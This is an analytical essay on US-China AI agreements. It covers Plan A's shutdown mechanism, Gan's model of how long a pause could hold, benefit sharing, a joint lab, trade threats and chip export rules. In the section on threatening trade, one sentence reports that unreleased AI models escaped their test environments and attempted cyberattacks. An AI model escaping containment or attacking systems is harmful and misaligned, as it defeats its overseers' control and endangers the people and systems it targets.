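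A pause has another problem if the world keeps making chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that AI could advance much faster after the deal collapsed than it would have with no deal. That matters a great deal to people who put the risk of disaster at 10 percent, but hardly at all to those who think disaster is nearly certain anyway.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, with chips that stop working unless China keeps sending them coded messages. China would put data centres in Canada under a similar arrangement. If either country broke the deal, the other could shut down the violator's AI, but would expect to lose its own in return.

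### A lead of one to two years

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues for nearly the opposite of an enforced tie. It calls for the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and thinks they could do so by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the most capable AI for repression and military advantage. It also expects a close race to make companies rush their safety work and governments reluctant to regulate. These policies would hold back Anthropic's competitors, though that does not make its fears unreasonable.

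Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. This view has some merit, because a country with an 18-month lead, unlike one with a six-month lead, can spend a year on extra testing and still be ahead.

But that argument concerns what the United States could safely do alone, and an agreement also needs China's consent. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give Washington the leverage to get it. Leverage might work on a follower that has given up hope of catching up, but one that still hopes to would be agreeing to a permanent disadvantage.

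### The objections to Plan A

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks that concerns about relative power would defeat both approaches. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Those are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as "technologically enforced containment". Better inspection would not help, because the two governments disagree about who gets what.

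Friedman is right about inspection, but acceptable terms may still exist, depending on what each government expects to happen without a deal. Suppose influence over AI is worth 100 in total. If the United States expects to get 80 by racing and China expects 45, they want at least 125 between them. An agreement would have to create another 25 in safety and savings before any division could satisfy both. If they both expected a split of 65 to 35, there would be no such shortfall. Two governments that each think they are winning are therefore harder to satisfy than a clear leader and follower.

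China may well be confident about its position. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months but lists many fields where China leads, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A rising power might see no need for one of the most invasive agreements in history. One of Plan A's authors replied that this would weaken China's reason to sign but strengthen America's, since the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal. That is true, but China would then be the reluctant side.

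The same critic objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is safe and American ones want a ban. The American president phones Xi, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic says that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system tries to do. A procedure acceptable to one government would probably be unacceptable to the other, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

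The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. The author argued that even without a better idea, open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation, and governments could handle disputes case by case.

This reply gives too little weight to the shutdown power, which governments do not have now. The critic notes that China might disable both countries' data centres over something unrelated to AI safety if its economy depended on them less. Experts would also argue about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can show that a country has launched missiles. Friedman adds that each side might strike first in a crisis, before it lost the chance. The draft superintelligence treaty at least says what happens when its two main members disagree.

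According to Friedman, individual authors at the AI Futures Project give its plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and their analysis shows about a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be badly damaged within ten years. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now favours introducing rules in the United States first and then inviting China to match them.

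### How long a pause could hold

Both the draft treaty and Plan A assume that a country could respond in time if its rival secretly broke the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time it would have. In the model, two countries pause AI development with one six months behind the other, and either may secretly start again.

The model begins with catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach a leader that has stopped. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Let G be the gap, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If these stay constant, catch-up time is

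T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

For example, suppose the gap starts at 1, and each month the follower's own research closes 0.034 of the initial gap while diffusion closes 13.2 percent of whatever is left. The follower would catch up in six months at its initial speed, but it needs 12 because it has less to learn as it gets closer. Gan's full model also starts at 12 months, with diffusion providing 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

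The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting its own programme. The window shrinks during a pause because both countries keep adding chips while their AI models stay the same. Gan assumes that their computing capacity doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats after two years can catch up in 5.7 months, less than half the time it would have needed at the start.

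Next comes the monitoring needed to deter cheating. Gan gives each country these payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If the rival detects the secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries are back in a race. Let p be the chance of this. Cheating does not pay if

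3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5

which means that p must be at least 32 percent. This is a surprisingly low figure, and it leaves a cheat with a 68 percent chance of success. It is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds coolly, but probably not enough to reassure the other side.

A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same 32 percent. With a window of w months, inspectors would have to detect a secret programme at an average rate of at least 0.383/w times a month.

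Finally, a country will accept monitoring only if it loses no more from it than it gains by pausing. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, and Gan sets the loss from monitoring at 27 for each unit of m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Most each country will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 |
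| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 0.0556 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 0.0556 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.0556 |

The two amounts are equal 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.9 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to the parties, but Plan A's pause would last five years.

### Why parity can shorten an agreement

If a follower has as many chips as the leader but its models are still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months. This takes less than six months because computing capacity has grown since the leader did the same work. Deterring this follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for it, so the agreement could not start.

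If the countries are also equal in capability, whichever one cheats is immediately ahead. How long the agreement lasts then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If the lead must equal 12 months of normal full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If six months of progress would be enough, the agreement cannot start.

| Rivals | Last month at the baseline monitoring cost | Last month at half the cost |
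|---|---|---|
| Follower with less compute, six months behind | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| Follower with equal compute, six months behind | Cannot start | 4.9 |
| Equal capability, a 6-month lead is decisive | Cannot start | 10.9 |
| Equal capability, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 | 26.2 |

The last three figures in the right-hand column come from applying Gan's formulas at half the monitoring cost. The agreement in the top row might last beyond month 31.8, but the model no longer applies after that point because the planned three-year pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Cheaper monitoring helps most where the rivals are close, because it can determine whether an agreement is possible at all. Doubling the cost would rule out an agreement even in the main example.

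This is a problem for anyone who wants to use parity to reassure rivals. If the follower builds up to an equal ceiling, the leader loses the head start that gave it time to respond, even though an equal ceiling may be the easiest to defend in public. Plan A's open research would also close the gap in models. But parity is not always worse. Gan finds that an agreement between equals lasts until month 22.8 if a lead becomes decisive only after 18 months of progress.

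The model partly supports Anthropic's preference for a large lead, since a longer lead takes China longer to erase and gives the United States more time to respond. But a lead may also mean that the United States expects to come out of a race with more power, which gives China less reason to comply. In the main example, the two countries would split control equally if they raced. If the United States would get 55 percent instead, China would gain less from pausing and be more tempted to cheat, so the agreement would end in month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would end in month 2.9.

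### What the dates depend on

Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and that the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan also assumes the monitoring cost. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, and that either side can restart without delay. A one-month delay in restarting moves the treaty's end from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

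The result also depends on treating the point at which the follower catches up as decisive. In the same calibration, a leader that observed the full three-year pause would fall behind but still reach the most advanced level of AI first. Alexander reports a much less worrying estimate from the AI Futures Project, that a secret project with 1.5 percent of China's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gaining that advantage would require much more than catching up with a frozen rival.

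Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the danger that inspectors learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider a main obstacle to arms control. Including that danger would probably shorten the agreement.

The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the dates, because it follows from growing computing capacity. A pause in AI development would therefore probably last longer if the countries also froze their chip stocks. This would hold the window at about the same length, but it would also keep China at its smaller stock. Gan suggests that requiring both countries to do the same safety research would be a less divisive addition. In the example, this requirement makes the pause safer and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

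A higher risk of catastrophe makes a pause more valuable, but it can make the threat to restart the race less credible. Gan also tries the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race from the start has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible after six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is 28 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. Plan A's shutdown power could avoid the credibility problem, since a country could punish cheating without racing.

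### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that there was an opportunity for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. The US and Chinese governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

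In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the talks are about the kind of system the draft treaty would ban. Both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

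Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China AI dialogue had begun, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

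These announcements do not set numerical limits on chips, training or capability, choose a unit of account, or provide for inspections. Washington and Beijing have not announced any exchange of figures comparable to SALT II's agreed list of each side's launchers and bombers, or to the register of every large group of chips that the draft superintelligence treaty would require within 120 days. The closest precedent for the incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before they agreed on their first missile limits.

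## Paying for restraint with AI benefits, access or trade

If a limit on AI would leave China worse placed than the United States, Washington could try to make up the difference with money, chips, access to American models, or a vote on what companies build next. These offers differ mainly in how much they would strengthen China and whether the United States could take them back.

| What is shared | Example | How it could strengthen the recipient | Can the giver take it back? |
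|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A share of AI profits, or of the tax on them | Depends on what it buys | Not once paid |
| Use of finished models | Requests sent over the internet to a model on the giver's computers | Better research and industry | Yes, at once |
| Chips and computing capacity | Shipped chips, or time on rented ones | Building and running its own models | Rented time yes, shipped chips no |
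| A say in development | A vote on when to train the next model | Delaying or redirecting its rival's work | Only by breaking the agreement |

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the options in much the same way. It identifies three motives for sharing: promoting economic growth in poorer countries, helping those countries develop and regulate AI on their own terms, and pursuing geopolitical goals, including rewarding governments that accept safety rules.

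Sharing AI benefits for either of the first two motives is a form of development aid. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. A cheaper subscription would help people there, but their governments were not close to building superintelligence. A payment for restraint goes to a government that could build dangerous AI, and it stops if the government builds it. This gives governments some reason to look as if they might build dangerous AI.

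The United States and China also use aid to win allies. Washington has pledged $100 million to expand access to AI in developing countries, and Beijing lists "shared benefits" among the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) compares this to the rivalry over foreign aid and warns that "sharing" may turn into dependency. Dennis and colleagues add that a leading power could use such aid to recruit countries to help keep AI technology from its competitor. That kind of sharing would make a US-China agreement harder to reach.

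### What equal incomes would buy

If AI earned the United States $300 billion a year and China $100 billion, an annual American payment of $100 billion to China would leave each with $200 billion. Under Grieco's formula, both governments should accept that split. But Dennis and colleagues point out that a recipient can spend cash on AI resources as easily as on anything else.

The following table starts with the 15 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents used earlier. It assumes that each country spends half its AI income on chips and that a billion dollars buys 32,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the 2025 price.

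| After three years | US chips | Chinese chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 29.4 million | 6.3 million | 4.7:1 |
| $100 billion a year in cash | 24.6 million | 11.1 million | 2.2:1 |
| $100 billion a year in medical results | 29.4 million | 7.7 million | 3.8:1 |

The cash payment equalises incomes and cuts the American lead in chips by more than half. In the bottom row, the United States instead gives China the designs for new drugs and treatments. Copying them costs almost nothing, so the American chip budget doesn't shrink. China still gains some computing power, because it saves $30 billion a year that it would have spent on health and puts half of that into chips.

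The example overstates how easily China could turn the money into chips. China cannot freely buy the best foreign chips, so at first it might have to spend the money on factories. Paying in cash would be safer still under an agreement that froze both countries' chip stocks, but a country that cheated could spend the money on a secret project. The 500,000 hidden chips in Plan A would cost about $16 billion, less than a sixth of one year's payment.

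Engineers could also make the chips less useful for building new models. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links between them and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry written questions and answers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access. The design would let a country run finished models without helping it much to train large ones. But running a model could still be dangerous if the model can design experiments and write the code for its successor.

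### Why revocable access creates dependence

Hosted access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers, gives the developer the most control. It can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off users who break the rules. Giving China this access would be a real concession, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main models there in January 2025. The developer would still have to prevent distillation, in which a user trains another model on the hosted model's outputs.

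Losing access can hurt a country far more than getting it helped. Suppose China's own models are worth 30 a year to its economy and hosted American models are worth 50, so switching gains China 20 a year. If Chinese hospitals and companies then rebuild their work around the American models and the domestic ones fall out of use, Washington can threaten a cut-off in which China would lose 50 a year.

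Dennis and colleagues worry about this mainly for poorer countries, which a leading power could pressure into policies they dislike. China can protect itself by keeping its own AI programme running, but the payment was meant to slow that programme.

A partial answer would be to store a copy of a somewhat older model in a third country, which would release it if the United States cut off access without good cause. The nuclear fuel reserve in Kazakhstan works similarly. China would lose less in a dispute, so it would need less insurance, but the United States would lose some of its power to punish cheating.

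### Promising a share of the windfall

Dennis and colleagues describe proposals in which a country leading in AI promises others part of its future profits and some useful technology, and they agree not to pursue risky AI projects of their own. If the promise is credible, a country that is behind may do better by investing less and accepting a share of the benefits than by racing to catch up.

The leading country's companies or taxpayers would pay. Under one version, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. World output is above $110 trillion, so with a 1 percent threshold, nobody would receive anything until a company's annual profits exceeded $1.1 trillion.

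Restraint would therefore come first and payment much later, so China would have to trust the United States to pay. Suppose control of the most advanced AI is worth 100, and China thinks it has a 30 percent chance of winning it in a race that would cost it 5. Racing is then worth 25 to China (30 minus 5). To match that, the United States would have to promise 50 if China saw a 50 percent chance of being paid, and the full 100 if China saw only a 25 percent chance.

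Past efforts to share wealth give China little reason to expect that AI benefits would be shared. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, with the excess going to its nonprofit, but later planned to drop the cap to attract investors.

Sharing technology in the meantime could make restraint harder to secure. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which a country too far behind to race joins in once shared technology narrows the gap. In the example, if American help raised China's chance of winning to 50 percent, racing would be worth 45 to China. With an even chance of being paid, China would then want a promise of 90 to hold back.

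Paying earlier would help, because the recipient would have an asset instead of a promise. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies now and pass on the dividends. The United States could still freeze the shares in a crisis, so China might prefer assets held outside American control.

### One laboratory for both countries

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones in January 2025, many Americans called for their government to win the AI race. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib argued for collaboration instead. They then proposed a joint lab in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025).

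They start from the premise that arms control saves money that governments can spend on schools or hospitals, whereas stopping AI means giving up new medicines, inventions and wealth. They also note that software can be copied for free. If the country with the best model always gave its rival a copy, neither could gain a decisive lead. But a promise to share is not believable, because a government could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one.

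Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading company from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into the best AI laboratory in the world. Both governments would fund it by putting their AI investments into it. The laboratory would build each new model once, adapt it into American and Chinese versions, and deliver both at the same time. The two countries would also split the computing capacity for running the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use without the chips to run it.

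That last term could be by far the largest payment in the plan. If it covered all the chips in the earlier example, the United States would have to hand over 6.75 million of them, which is 45 percent of its chips and worth about $210 billion. An American government might refuse to do that even if it agreed to share a model, which it could copy for nothing.

The joint laboratory would have better staff and more money than any secret competitor, which should stop either side from leaving. This is plausible as long as both governments keep funding it. But researchers from each country would learn everything the other knew, which Goldstein and Salib count as an advantage, and a government could use that knowledge to start a secret project slightly ahead of the shared model. Gan's model suggests that this is especially dangerous between equals. Inspectors would still need to look for a secret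 second laboratory.

The United States would also find it hard to reverse the merger. If the laboratory broke up after three years, China would keep its version of the model, the researchers and any chips already delivered. The argument for accepting that risk is that a race may end in war or in AI that neither country controls. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to spend more on safety because it would not have to worry about falling behind.

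### Monitoring mainly the United States

Scher and Thiergart describe a different bargain in a hypothetical scenario at the end of their report on verification. An American company, working with its government, builds AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the AI will rapidly build far better systems, and threatens war if the work continues. The two countries then agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly.

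Most of the monitoring would apply to the United States because China has too few chips to need much. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or some of the income from American growth. Scher and Thiergart set the story in early 2026 and offered it as a plausible future, not their main forecast.

The United States would slow down and share models or money, and in return China would not attack. The sharing would continue for as long as the agreement lasted. Chinese inspectors could detect an American attempt to speed up, and China could then renew its threat to attack. If China broke its side, the United States could stop the payments or cut off access to models it hosted, but it could not recover models it had handed over outright.

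This is fairer than it looks, since inspectors would learn most by monitoring the country with the chips. But China would have been rewarded for threatening war and could threaten it again. The inspections could also help an attacker, the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. An American government might accept these terms to avoid a nuclear war, but it would probably also start moving its most valuable chips somewhere harder to attack.

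### Threatening trade instead

By October 2026 the leaders of several American AI companies were calling for slower development, after unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib responded with *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

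China's refusal to stay second could equally be a reason to offer it better terms. A threat makes refusal worse for China, but gives it no assurance that it will ever catch up. Pressure therefore makes most sense alongside terms both countries could accept.

Suppose pacing would cost China 10. The United States could offer China 12 to agree, or threaten trade restrictions that would cost China 12 and the United States 8. Either way, China is 2 better off agreeing than refusing. If China agrees, the United States pays 12 if it made the offer and nothing if it made the threat. If China refuses the offer, the United States keeps its money, but if China defies the threat, the United States must either impose the restrictions and lose 8 or back down.

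Relative gains make the threat more believable. If Washington carries it out, the United States loses less than China does, and Grieco's formula gives

U = −8 − k(−12 + 8) = −8 + 4k

If k is above 2, the United States would rather impose the restrictions than not, so China would believe a threat to impose them. But China might also expect the restrictions to continue even after it had agreed to every demand, in which case the threat would not work.

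Chinese retaliation can reverse this result. If it raises the American loss to 14 while China still loses 12, then

U = −14 − k(−12 + 14) = −14 − 2k

which is negative for every k. China does have ways to retaliate. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The wider trade truce needs renewing by 10 January.

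A threat to cut off all trade would also be expensive to carry out. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts the cost of a sharp break with the Chinese economy at more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over ten years. That is about $100 billion a year, as much as the payment in the earlier example, although lost sales are not the same as lost income. Restricting only some goods would cost less but be a weaker threat. Washington has also lost some credibility. A commentary in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that its policy of pausing tariffs for 90 days was losing its value as leverage.

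If China is paid, it is better off than before and wants the arrangement to continue. Signing under threat leaves it 10 worse off and gives it a reason to cheat as soon as it finds other customers. Payments carry a similar risk, since the recipient can ask for more each year.

### Can chip access be both a bargaining chip and a security measure?

American policy on chips has moved between selling access and withholding it, and the sales have been for revenue rather than for limits on Chinese AI. In August 2025 the Trump administration let the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD resume selling some advanced AI chips to China if 15 percent of the revenue went to the US Treasury, down from the 20 percent Trump had first asked for. In December 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) treats these decisions as deal-making that is displacing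 technology policy.

It is unclear how much China valued the offer. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States got little in return and that China did not want the chips. But according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, enough to more than double the Chinese stock in the earlier example. Both accounts can be true, because Beijing wants its companies to rely on Chinese chips while the companies want the best chips they can get. The Chinese government may therefore offer little restraint in return for chips that its companies would pay a great deal for.

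But in November 2026 the administration tightened its controls. A rule that took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, requires data centres to have a licence to use advanced American chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because of the risk that the chips end up in China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said it was meant to stop the use of remote computing to get around existing controls.

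To Beijing, the timing could look like a tactic Dennis and colleagues warn about, in which a government introduces a restriction to trade away later. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the summit left the dispute unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government has announced any exchange of chip access for limits on AI.

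Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) estimates how much is at stake by comparing the computing capacity installed in the United States with all the capacity available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In its transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the US government enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and stops allowing H200 exports.

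| US advantage in computing capacity | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict policy | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese factories do badly, moving from the strict policy to the transactional one would cut the American advantage in 2030 from 17 times to 5. Washington could reasonably demand serious limits in return for giving up so much. If the factories do well, the advantage would fall only from 5 times to 3, and China would have less reason to make concessions in exchange. The United States therefore has an incentive to sell access before Chinese production improves, but also to wait if it thinks AI will soon automate AI research, because extra chips would be most dangerous then.

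Some Americans oppose offering China chips at all. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips to China, arguing that Chinese policy makes it nearly meaningless to separate civilian from military buyers. Rhodium Group describes a related argument from supporters of speed limits on American AI, who think the United States can safely slow down only if controls slow China too. On that view, a deal that gives China chips has to restrain Chinese development at least as much as the controls did.

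AI Frontiers suggests a middle course of tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, to keep the American advantage at a fixed, favourable level. This would enforce a fixed ratio through trade, without China having to sign an agreement. But the rule would also have to limit the number of chips, because if exported chips were half as good as the best American ones, China could make up the difference by buying twice as many.

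Chip access can serve both purposes if the United States rents out the chips instead of shipping them. It could license Chinese use for a month at a time, check what the chips are doing, and end access if China exceeds the agreed limits. Rhodium Group thinks Washington must first shut down smuggling and unregulated renting. A bargain depends on this, because China won't accept limits on AI in return for chips it can already get.

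The licences would also need to be open-ended. Suppose each month of access is worth 1 to China and breaking the limits is worth 5. Under a twelve-month contract, China has a reason to comply for the first seven months, but after the eighth it has only 4 months of access left to lose and would gain more by cheating. Renewing the contract regularly would keep enough future access at stake. It would also keep China dependent on American chips, so Beijing would probably go on building its own.
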